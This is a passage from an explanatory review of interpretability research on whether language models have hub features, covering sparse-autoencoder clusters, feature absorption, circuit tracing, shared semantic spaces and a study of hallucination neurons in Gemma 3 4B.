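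This hub marks a property that any of the seven days can have, so it is not a parent feature. A latent for "day of the week" would fire for all seven days whether or not there was a space. Clarke and colleagues found the same arrangement for months, and other hubs in that layer separate "-ise" from "-ize", "-ist" from "-ism" and "German" from "Germans". The groups also have odd gaps. The months cluster has no spoke for May, although the SAE has a latent for May that belongs to no cluster. In Gemma-2-2b, a cluster for number words covers "two" to "ten" but not "one".

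A cluster in the thirteenth layer of Gemma-2-2b comes closer to having a parent. All its latents fire on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. The hub is active in every case and by itself seems to stand for "one of", while the spokes respond to phrases such as "some of" and "all of". The meaning depends predictably on the combination of spokes, which Clarke and colleagues call composition. When the "some of" spoke is stronger than the "all of" spoke, the text tends to contain something like "many of", and when it is weaker, something like "almost all of".

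In other clusters, latents fire together because a word is ambiguous. Five latents in GPT-2 Small respond to different uses of "how", including questions ("how did you guys meet?") and degree ("how difficult this issue is"). For a phrase like "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, several of these latents share the activation.

The shape of the graph might distinguish the two cases. One conjecture is that composition gives a hub with spokes, whereas ambiguity gives links between nearly all the latents. This is plausible because a single modifier can combine with many mutually exclusive alternatives, while any two readings of a word can be confused. But another five latents in GPT-2 Small seem to show composition without a hub. They fire on the strings of characters at the end of social media links, and their relative strengths track how far into the string the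 token is. The examples are also hand-picked. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues searched clusters of five to seven latents for ones they could interpret, so nobody knows how common either shape is.

The weekday cluster may be one circular feature that the SAE has split into pieces, since the days formed a ring in calendar order when Clarke and colleagues plotted the activations. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests for this more generally by counting how many dimensions account for 80% of the variation within each group of latents with similar directions. The median group had 2.18 times as many latents as dimensions in GPT-2 and 1.67 times as many in Mistral-7B. With an 80% threshold, even directions at right angles to one another would give a ratio between about 1.25 and 1.5, so there is some shared structure, but not much of it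 in Mistral-7B.

### Modules for countries and relations

The graphs above come from single layers and show only which features fire together. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, followed latents through all the layers of Gemma 2 2B and then intervened on them. A typical prompt gave the capitals of three countries and ended with "The capital city of China is". In each layer, they kept every latent that was among the five most active on at least one token. They linked latents in neighbouring layers if their activations over the prompt correlated above 0.9, discarded latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, and treated each remaining connected group as a component.

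Two or three components per prompt usually had much larger effects than the others. The model normally answered "Beijing" with a probability of 97%. After Deng and colleagues set the China component to zero, the top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw and Rome, so the model still named capitals but had lost the country. They could also replace one component with another. Silencing China and amplifying Nigeria made the model answer "Abuja". They counted a replacement as successful if it produced the right answer to the altered question:

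| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These interventions are better evidence than the correlations used to identify the components. China is named once in the prompt, and any two latents active only at that token have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent. This may be why no latent in the Spain components had an automatic description that mentioned Spain, and why some components for the word "beautiful" included latents described as being about Scotland.

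The components have no obvious centre. They control the model's answers more fully than single latents do, which suggests that no single latent can replace the group. But the method would probably have missed a general parent, because it discards latents that fire on more than 1% of text, and a latent for something as broad as "place" could easily exceed that. Different countries share the relation components. The component for "language" was almost the same whether the prompt was about China or Nigeria, and it worked in combination with either. Country components mostly begin in the first layer, whereas relation components are concentrated in later ones. As with the days of the week, the shared element modifies the related concepts and is not a more general version of them.

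### How a parent latent falls silent

Parent features may be so hard to find partly because of the SAE itself. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied how SAEs represent the first letter of a word. The first letter acts as a parent feature because, for example, whenever the word "short" is present, so is a word starting with S.

Feature splitting is the milder of the two effects. A latent that covers a general feature in a narrow SAE is replaced by several more specific ones in a wider SAE. For example, one SAE for Gemma-2-2B splits "starts with L" into one latent for the capital letter and another for the lowercase letter. Both are still easy to interpret, but there is no longer a single general latent for them to gather around.

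In feature absorption, the parent latent survives but stops firing when certain children are present, which reduces the penalty on total activation. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are two directions of length 1 at right angles, and every dog is also an animal. If the SAE has a separate latent for each feature, both must fire at 1 for a dog, for a total activation of 2. The SAE can instead point its "dog" latent along the diagonal between the two directions. This latent then reconstructs the animal part as well, so "animal" only needs to fire for other animals. The new "dog" direction also has length 1, so the latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to reproduce the sum of the two features.

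| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents: animal / dog | After absorption: animal / dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5% | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1.41 |
| Other animal | 20% | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| No animal | 75% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Average total activation | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both versions reconstruct every input perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The encoder achieves this by subtracting the dog direction from the animal direction, which gives the "animal" latent $1 - 1 = 0$ on a dog and still gives it 1 on a horse. Chanin and colleagues prove a general version in which absorption can be partial. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of parent and child together, $p_{10}$ the probability of the parent alone and $\delta$ the degree of absorption from 0 to 1, the average total activation is

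$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

The total falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, as long as the child ever occurs. In their version, the child's direction can grow longer than 1, and the total drops from 0.30 to 0.25 in the example. With directions of fixed length it drops less, but full absorption still gives the lowest total.

They also trained SAEs with four latents on artificial data made from four features, with the same parent and child frequencies as in the example. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. Absorption was only partial if the parent's strength varied, or if the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that limits how many latents may fire instead of penalizing activation.

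Absorption is a serious problem for the search for hubs because it can hide the parent that would have been the hub. In the example, it lowers the correlation between "animal" and "dog" from 0.40 to −0.11 and their Jaccard similarity from 0.2 to 0, so a graph of latents that fire together would not link the parent to its child. The parent also fires less often as the SAE learns more children. If the SAE also had latents for three other kinds of animal, each in 5% of inputs, the "animal" latent would fire in only 5% of inputs instead of 25%. Absorption therefore hides a parent most thoroughly when the SAE has learned the most complete set of its children.

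This happens in a real model with the word "short". One SAE for the fourth layer of Gemma-2-2B has a latent that identifies words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect). It doesn't fire on "short", but a latent for the word "short" does. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from the activations, to find the direction the model uses for the letter S. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating it affected the model's spelling of "short" much more than ablating any other latent. The effect nearly disappeared when they first removed the latent's component along the probe's direction.

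To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words whose first letter the probe identified but on which all the main latents for that letter were inactive. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if one other latent pointed partly in the probe's direction and ablating it had a far larger effect than ablating any of the rest. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and their own for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents per token, and it followed no clear pattern across layers.

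They consider the measure conservative because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token. A more important limitation is that these rates all concern spelling, not concepts. Spelling is a clean test because the correct first letter is never in doubt, but an "animal" latent might miss poodles more or less often than an S latent misses "short".

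The penalty argument also shows only that absorption lowers the penalty, not that training will produce it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. None recovered all the features, and none merged a parent with its child. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with 10 to 28 times as much activity as the true features had, and the latent closest to a typical feature had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Changing the share of features that belonged to parent–child pairs from none to all had almost no effect. Another 3,300 fits with a more common training procedure also produced no merges.

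This is compatible with the findings on Gemma because the two settings differ. In Plascencia's data, a child occurs in one input out of 1,024, about 50 times less often than in the four-feature experiment, so absorbing it saves very little. About eight features are also active at once. Plascencia notes that the experiment used the original type of SAE, without later improvements. Still, a calculation with two features is a poor guide to what an SAE with hundreds of features will learn.

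### Dictionaries that make room for parents

One way to preserve parent features is to change the SAE. Matryoshka SAEs contain several nested dictionaries, and training requires the smaller ones to reconstruct the input by themselves. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "animal" but none for "dog". On a dog, that dictionary's squared error is 1 if "animal" fires and 2 if it doesn't, so keeping "animal" silent on dogs adds 0.05 to the average error. It reduces the sparsity penalty by only about 0.03 times the penalty's weight in the loss. That weight is usually small (Chanin and colleagues used 0.00003 in their experiments with four features), so absorption usually increases the total loss.

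*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tested this design on artificial data with a known tree of 20 concepts: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. It also introduced a rival called MP-SAE, after an older algorithm known as matching pursuit. An ordinary SAE computes all its activations in one step. MP-SAE picks the latent that best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, picks the latent that best matches what is left, and so on. With only slight overlap between the concepts, the results were:

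| Type of SAE | Keeps children separate from parents | Preserves similarities between siblings |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the original type) | no | yes |
| BatchTopK (limits the number of active latents) | no | yes |
| Matryoshka | yes | no |
| MP-SAE | yes | yes |

The Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption but gave siblings negative similarities that the true concepts didn't have, which is a drawback for studying whether related features lie close together. MP-SAE preserved both kinds of structure at low and moderate overlap, but both kinds deteriorated when siblings overlapped heavily.

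MP-SAE also reconstructed the activations of four vision models more accurately than the other types with the same number of active latents. On models that handle both pictures and captions, ordinary SAEs tended to learn separate latents for the two, while MP-SAE found more latents that responded to both. However, *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents only preliminary results for language models and warns that the method may work poorly on flat or tangled representations. The selection rule also doesn't prevent absorption. If the dictionary contains the diagonal from the earlier example, a dog matches it with a score of 1.41 and matches "animal" and "dog" with scores of 1, so the rule picks the diagonal and nothing is left for "animal" to reconstruct. MP-SAE's success on the tree therefore depended on training not producing such directions.

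Other designs build the tree into the dictionary, and Plascencia summarises three of them. Muchane and colleagues add an explicit semantic hierarchy to the SAE. Luo and colleagues learn the features together with the links between parents and children, producing a forest. Cao and colleagues, who developed the Tree SAE, argue that a latent doesn't qualify as a parent merely because it is active whenever its child is, so they add a condition on reconstruction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some latents fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens, and without the extra condition, a latent that fired nearly everywhere would count as a parent of almost anything. But when a design can only produce trees, finding a tree in its output is weak evidence that the model contains one.

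A meta-SAE is a second SAE trained to break the directions of the first one's latents into parts. In principle, this could recover a parent that has been absorbed into its children. Chanin and colleagues describe a case in which a meta-SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into components such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Einstein belongs under both "German" and "physicist", neither of which contains the other, so a tree that allows each child only one parent can't represent both relationships.

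*MetaSAEs* (2026) trains the two SAEs together and penalises the first for latents that the second can decompose. At the paper's preferred setting, this increased reconstruction error by 9.3% in GPT-2 large and 8.2% in Gemma 2 9B. Of the six settings tested on Gemma, only that one clearly made the latents easier to interpret by an automated measure. Its effects on how often latents fire together were small and mixed. The Gemma SAEs had not finished training, so the Gemma results are only a rough indication.

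### The geometry of a parent and its children

Researchers can also look for a parent concept in the arrangement of directions, whether or not any latent fires for it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* summarises Park and colleagues as saying that, in language models, parent and child concepts tend to occupy subspaces at right angles to each other, while concepts on the same level form the corners of a shape such as a triangle or a tetrahedron.

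A small example in three dimensions shows what this implies. Let "animal" be the direction $(1, 0, 0)$, and let each kind of animal be that direction plus a part of its own, at right angles to it:

$$\text{dog} = (1, 1, 0), \qquad \text{cat} = (1, -0.5, 0.87), \qquad \text{horse} = (1, -0.5, -0.87)$$

The parts specific to dog, cat and horse form an equilateral triangle and add up to zero, so the average of the three vectors is exactly "animal". Each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "animal" but only 0.25 with each of the other two. In this sense the related concepts gather around a more general one. But the centre is only what they have in common, and any vectors with a shared component would have such a centre, even if the network had no unit there.

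In this example, the diagonal direction that the "dog" latent learned is the sum of the animal part and the dog part, which is also the vector for "dog". The latent may therefore be a faithful copy of how the model represents dogs. Absorption is then not a problem if the goal is to detect dogs, but it makes the "animal" latent misleading if the goal is to know when the model represents an animal.

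Absorbed parents might be recoverable from these directions. Two absorbing latents, one for "dog" and one for "cat", would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if their specific parts were at right angles, because both contain "animal". *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* uses 0.5 as its threshold for linking latents in Mistral-7B, so this pair would just qualify. In practice the shared part can be far smaller. The latent for "short" had a similarity of 0.12 with the direction for S, so two latents like it would have a similarity of only $0.12^2 \approx 0.014$ from their common letter, which is too small for any clustering method to find. A probe can find the parent, but only if one already knows which parent to look for.

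### Model, data or dictionary?

Much of the structure in the co-occurrence graphs comes from the SAE's dictionary, and a hub that depends on the SAE's width or sparsity is not a property of the language model. The clusters shrink when one trains a wider SAE on the same model. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE may have to combine latents for "red" and "circle" because it has no room for "red circle". They also found that the cluster for quantities had more distinct categories, with less composition, in an SAE with about 22 active latents per token than in one with about 80.

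Hierarchy also comes from the data. Dogs are animals in any collection of text, so accurate detectors for dogs and animals would be nested in every model, and even in a handwritten list of labels. The artificial data that produced absorption did not come from a language model. Finding that one latent is active whenever another is therefore shows that both are accurate, but provides little evidence about how the model organises information.

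The best evidence that the model itself contains general features comes from interventions. The "starts with S" direction matters for spelling "short" even though the SAE's latent for S is inactive there, so the model has the general feature in this case and the SAE fails to capture it. Intervening on the component for "language" likewise changes the model's answers about many countries. Both results support the existence of general features that many specific ones share, but they don't show that the specific features depend on the general one for their position.

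Clarke and colleagues leave the causal role of their clusters to future work, but the geometry suggests a test. In the three-dimensional example, dog and cat are 1.73 apart both before and after projecting out "animal". If real models work this way, suppressing the parent direction should stop the model from identifying dogs and cats as animals but leave it able to tell them apart. If the parent does organise its children, suppressing it should also make them harder to tell apart.

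## Does computation pass through hub features or a shared space?

Circuit tracing follows influence from feature to feature through the weights, so unlike co-activation graphs, it can reveal wiring hubs. The hub features found so far serve narrow purposes. The evidence is better for a shared space, in which many computations use the same directions.

### Measuring influence between features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLP blocks of a language model with a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of the MLP blocks instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature has one encoder, which reads the residual stream at a particular layer, and a separate decoder for every MLP output from that layer onwards. The direct influence of a source feature $s$ on a later target feature $t$ depends on how well what $s$ writes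 matches what $t$ reads. The virtual weight measures this:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The sum covers everything that $s$ writes before $t$ reads, and the brackets denote an inner product.

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another on a single prompt. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is $a_s w_{st}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $w_{st}$ is the virtual weight plus any influence that travels through attention, which moves information between tokens. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed. As a result, the edges leading to a feature add up to its total input, but the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one token and not another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added that information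 to the graphs.

Virtual weights don't depend on the prompt, but many of them are meaningless. Millions of features share the residual stream, so even two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight. Target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, corrects for this by using co-activation:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

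The fraction is the average activation of the source, weighted by how active the target is. Suppose a "Texas" feature has two decoders, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, before the layer where an "Austin" feature reads with the encoder $(0.5, 1)$. The decoders add up to $(2, 1)$, so the virtual weight is $2 \cdot 0.5 + 1 \cdot 1 = 2$. Their activations on four tokens are:

| Token | Texas | Austin | Product |
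|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At token 1, the edge in the attribution graph is $3 \cdot 2 = 6$, ignoring attention. The average product is 1.5 and the average activation of "Austin" is 1, so the TWERA is $1.5 \cdot 2 = 3$. Another target that never fires alongside "Texas" would score 0, as intended, even with a virtual weight of 10. But a target with a weight of 1.2 that fires only at token 1 would score $3 \cdot 1.2 = 3.6$, outranking "Austin".

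A hub in a TWERA graph is therefore partly a co-activation hub. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights have strong TWERA values. TWERA can also miss inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two never fire together, so their TWERA is zero however strong the connection. This is a serious gap because inhibition can link many features to one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known people and things suppress the features that lead the model to decline to answer.

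A feature's number of links also depends on the type of transcoder. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features in the first layer. An early feature can gain direct links to much later ones in the cross-layer version because its decoders reach every layer. The graphs predict real effects reasonably well. The estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first in the original model, but the predictions become much less accurate many layers downstream.

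Some features act as collection points. Ameisen and colleagues report that "harmful requests" features in Haiku receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm, and that features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. Addition needs this intermediate step because a feature that adds up separate inputs for the two numbers can't fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also firing for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The total input across the first two sums is the same as across the last two.

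No single feature does the whole calculation. For 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the tens digit was still correct without the last-digit path.

### Two features for "green"

In May 2026, Anthropic published a preliminary note on using TWERA to tell similar features apart, and asked readers to treat it like informal results shared at a lab meeting. Two of the features, A and B, seem to represent "green". They fire on similar text, promote similar output tokens and are in similar middle layers. When prompted for the colour of grass, the model outputs "Green". Inhibiting B changes this to "Red", while inhibiting A has no effect.

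Their downstream connections suggest why. Feature A leads to features for hexadecimal colour codes, while feature B leads to a wider range of features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". Inhibiting feature A does change the model's answer when it is asked for the hex value of green, from the usual 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. If the right feature ranked $r$ out of $n$, the normalised rank was $(r-1)/(n-1)$, so 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5.

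| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus downstream features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, guessing would put the right feature in position 3 on average. A score of 0.457 corresponds to position 2.8, and 0.355 to position 2.4, so the usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing, and the downstream features helped a little. With only ten groups and no reported margin of error, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

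This supports using a feature's connections to work out what it does, but it doesn't show that hubs matter more than other features. Opus's input showed which features were downstream, but nobody tested whether features with more targets had larger effects. Another of the note's examples gives some evidence against a general hub. In a question about the colour of a sapphire, inhibiting a feature for naming blue changed the answer to "red", but inhibiting what seemed to be a general colour feature did nothing. If answers about particular colours depended on that general feature, inhibiting it should have changed this answer, unless other features compensated.

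### Does a merged node exist in the model?

General features may be missing from these graphs because the transcoder has split them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. To make the graphs readable, they merge features with the same role into a "supernode" by hand. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. In a prompt about an acronym, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features influence the same later features.

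Merging features into a supernode can create a hub. If three features each influence two targets, and no targets are shared, each feature has two outgoing links but the supernode has six. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. They acknowledge that grouping by hand probably loses information.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested whether such groups have a causal role. They used Gemma-2-2B and the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their method grouped 458 features into eight supernodes, such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)", according to how each feature responded to a few related prompts. A hand-labelled graph had only 21 features in five supernodes. Birardi and Paulo then took prompts about each of the other 49 states, suppressed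 that state's features, amplified those from the Dallas graph, and checked whether the model answered "Austin".

| Features amplified | Successful swaps out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Automatic supernodes | 40 |
| Supernodes labelled by hand | 38 |
| Most influential features, whatever their meaning | at most 6 |
| Random features from the same layers | 0 |

Across all 2,450 pairs of states, the automatic supernodes succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features. They did about as well on book authors (77.8%) but worse on company founders (41.7%) and much worse on painters (18.9%).

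The features in a supernode evidently have a joint effect that random sets of the same size lack. However, a swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked, and one of these amplified only the features for the answer. Two groupings of very different sizes also worked almost equally well, so the experiment can't show where a supernode's boundary lies. Birardi and Paulo describe their categories as a deliberate simplification of a finer structure. The single node is only a way of drawing a group of features in the diagram, although the causal role they share is a property of the model.

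### A shared space for languages and images

A hub could also be a region of activation space that many kinds of input pass through. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) borrows this idea from the hub-and-spoke account of the brain. It proposes that the middle layers of a language model place inputs with similar meanings close together, whether they are in English, Chinese, code or pictures. It also proposes that the model's dominant language "anchors" this space, meaning that the hidden states lie close to words of that language, though nobody put those words there on purpose.

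To test the first claim, Wu and colleagues compared hidden states for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. In four models, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. This is fairly weak evidence, because two sentences on the same topic would also be more similar than two random ones. In a stricter test, they swapped the two names in a formal description of a sentence, so that "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" had to match the right seller and buyer, not just the right words. The sentence was still closer to the correct description than to the swapped one, although one of the models, BLOOM, did little better than chance.

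The evidence for the second claim comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer to see which tokens it is closest to. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its hidden states from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, whose training data are mostly Chinese, the hidden states for English text were closer to Chinese in some intermediate layers. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, showed no clear dominant language in its middle layers, but translations were still close together there, so the shared space doesn't seem to need a dominant language as an anchor.

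Interventions provide stronger evidence than similarity. Wu and colleagues used English words to change how the models processed other kinds of input:

| Input | Intervention | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sums such as "4=1+3" | Shift "three" towards "two", so that the model writes "4=1+2+1" | over 90% |
| Python code | Use "start" and "end" to turn `range(end)` into `range(0, end)` | 67% |
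| Pictures of two colours | Replace one colour with the English word for another | over 80% |

The sums are the most convincing case because the model had to add "+1" to keep the equation true, which means it used the altered number in further computation. With pictures, the model might have just repeated the inserted word. Wu and colleagues controlled for this by altering only one of the two colours and requiring the model to name both correctly. The success rates are for the best intervention strength or layer, so they are better evidence of what the shared space can do than of how reliably it works.

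Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested the role of the dominant language by training their own models. Four models with 12 layers learned from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the share of English ranging from 20% to 90%. Harrasse and colleagues then measured how evenly each transcoder feature fired across the languages. If $p_l$ is the share of a feature's activity in language $l$, its score is

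$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l .$$

A feature scores 0 if it fires in only one language, 0.43 if it fires equally in two, and 1 if it fires equally in all five. Scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, whatever the share of English in the training data. A model trained only on the other four languages showed the same pattern. This agrees with the result from BLOOM.

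Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is a property of the architecture. But the pattern was absent from their four-layer models, which were also smaller and trained on simple stories, so it must depend on more than the basic design. The score also can't distinguish a feature for an idea from one for punctuation, since both may fire in every language, and each layer's average gives more weight to features that fire often. The hub-like units in this study may instead be a small set of very active features in the final layers. Harrasse and colleagues found that these features help determine the output language, and that intervening on them can replace one language with another.

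### Representations that are widely broadcast

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes and a small shared workspace that all of them can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

The Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same token and all later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix $J_\ell$. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the output matrix $W_U$ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Each direction shows how the model represents a token that it may output later. About 25 of these directions are active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

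Gurnee and colleagues tested whether different computations use the same directions by swapping one concept for another. They measured how much of the "France" and "China" directions an activation contained, swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. The same swap made the model answer questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, and 101 did when the swap was made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere.

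The shared directions also have a large effect on the model's answers relative to their share of variance. Gurnee and colleagues built a separate probe for the unstated step ("spider") in prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and split it into a part inside the shared space and a part outside. The inside part held only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28%, and this fell to 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the shared space.

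The model does much of its work outside this space. When a passage was in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the space made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step, but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice exams. This damage was far more selective than the collapse caused by removing a few critical neurons.

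Gurnee and colleagues also looked for broadcasting in the weights. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplified the shared directions about ten times as much as random ones, but it amplified the output directions of single neurons only about as much as random ones. Part of this difference follows from the method, since the Jacobian lens picks directions that the model's output is sensitive to, and later layers would be expected to amplify those. The evidence from attention is harder to explain this way. When the researchers ablated the 1% of attention heads that best relay the shared directions, the rate at which the model could report a concept they had inserted fell from 54% to 9%. Ablating random heads from the same layers did not reduce the rate.

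The comparison with the brain is looser. Gurnee and colleagues did not find clearly separate specialised processes, and the broadcasting happens in a single pass through the layers, without the feedback loops that the theory describes in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed that theory, comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They report that Gurnee and colleagues changed their paper partly in response to their questions, so the commentary is not a fully independent check.

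The shared space is a hub only in that many components read from it. It contains a direction for every token, and none of them is central. In one experiment, the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, and about six of the words it had already read were detectable in the space at any point. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole category was detectable after the first few, including words that had not yet appeared. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model representing the category through its members. It could also happen if the directions for related words overlap, because a strong signal along the "shark" direction would then also raise the score for "whale". In either case, the members can appear together without a separate "animal" unit connecting them.

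## How can a unit look like a hub without being one?

Some apparent hubs come from the method used to find them. For example, neuron 4288 in layer 20 of Google's Gemma 3 4B (L20:N4288) looked like a hub for hallucination because it had by far the largest weight in a detector of false answers. But it did poorly on six further tests.

### The hallucination detector

A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible answer that is false. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons whose activity predicts this. They asked six models trivia questions, ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was producing the answer itself, ignoring filler such as "The answer is". If $h_t$ is the output of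 the MLP block at token $t$, and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron $j$, the contribution is

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}.$$

A logistic regression takes the averages of these contributions as inputs, gives each neuron a weight $\theta_j$, and estimates the probability of a hallucination from the weighted sum. Training minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$, an L1 penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons. A smaller $C = 1/\lambda$ means a stronger penalty and fewer H-neurons. Gao and colleagues chose the $C$ that gave the highest sum of the detector's accuracy and the model's accuracy on trivia when the H-neurons were suppressed.

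In Gemma 3 4B, about one neuron in 10,000 was an H-neuron. The detector built from these neurons classified 76.9% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 62.0% for one built from the same number of random neurons. Multiplying the H-neurons' activations by up to 3 generally made the six models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages and obey harmful instructions.

### Six tests of one neuron

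In *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, Hugo Nguyen describes repeating the study on Gemma 3 4B. With $C = 1$, he found 38 H-neurons among 348,160 neurons, and the detector was 76.5% accurate on 780 new questions. His *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* lists a weight of 12.17 for L20:N4288 and 7.39 for the next neuron. He then ran six tests, which he reports in *Neuron 4288*. This was one person's project, apparently for a course, and he chose the thresholds himself.

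| Test | Result for L20:N4288 | Nguyen's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hallucinations alone (AUC) | 0.590 | best single neuron: 0.703 |
| Gap between true and false answers (Cohen's d) | 0.326 | threshold: 0.5 |
| Penalty strengths at which it has a weight | 3 of 9 | should be stable |
| Examples on which it contributes most | 7.4% | threshold: 30% |
| Accuracy lost without it | 1.03 points | threshold: 2 points |
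| Highest correlation with another neuron | 0.492 | no numerical threshold |

The AUC is the chance that a random false answer scores higher than a random true one, so guessing gives 0.5. Cohen's d is the difference between the average scores of false and true answers, in standard deviations. Nguyen concluded that none of the six tests supported a unique hub.

The tests in the first two rows provide almost the same information. If the neuron's values follow normal distributions with equal spread, a Cohen's d of 0.326 implies an AUC of 0.59.

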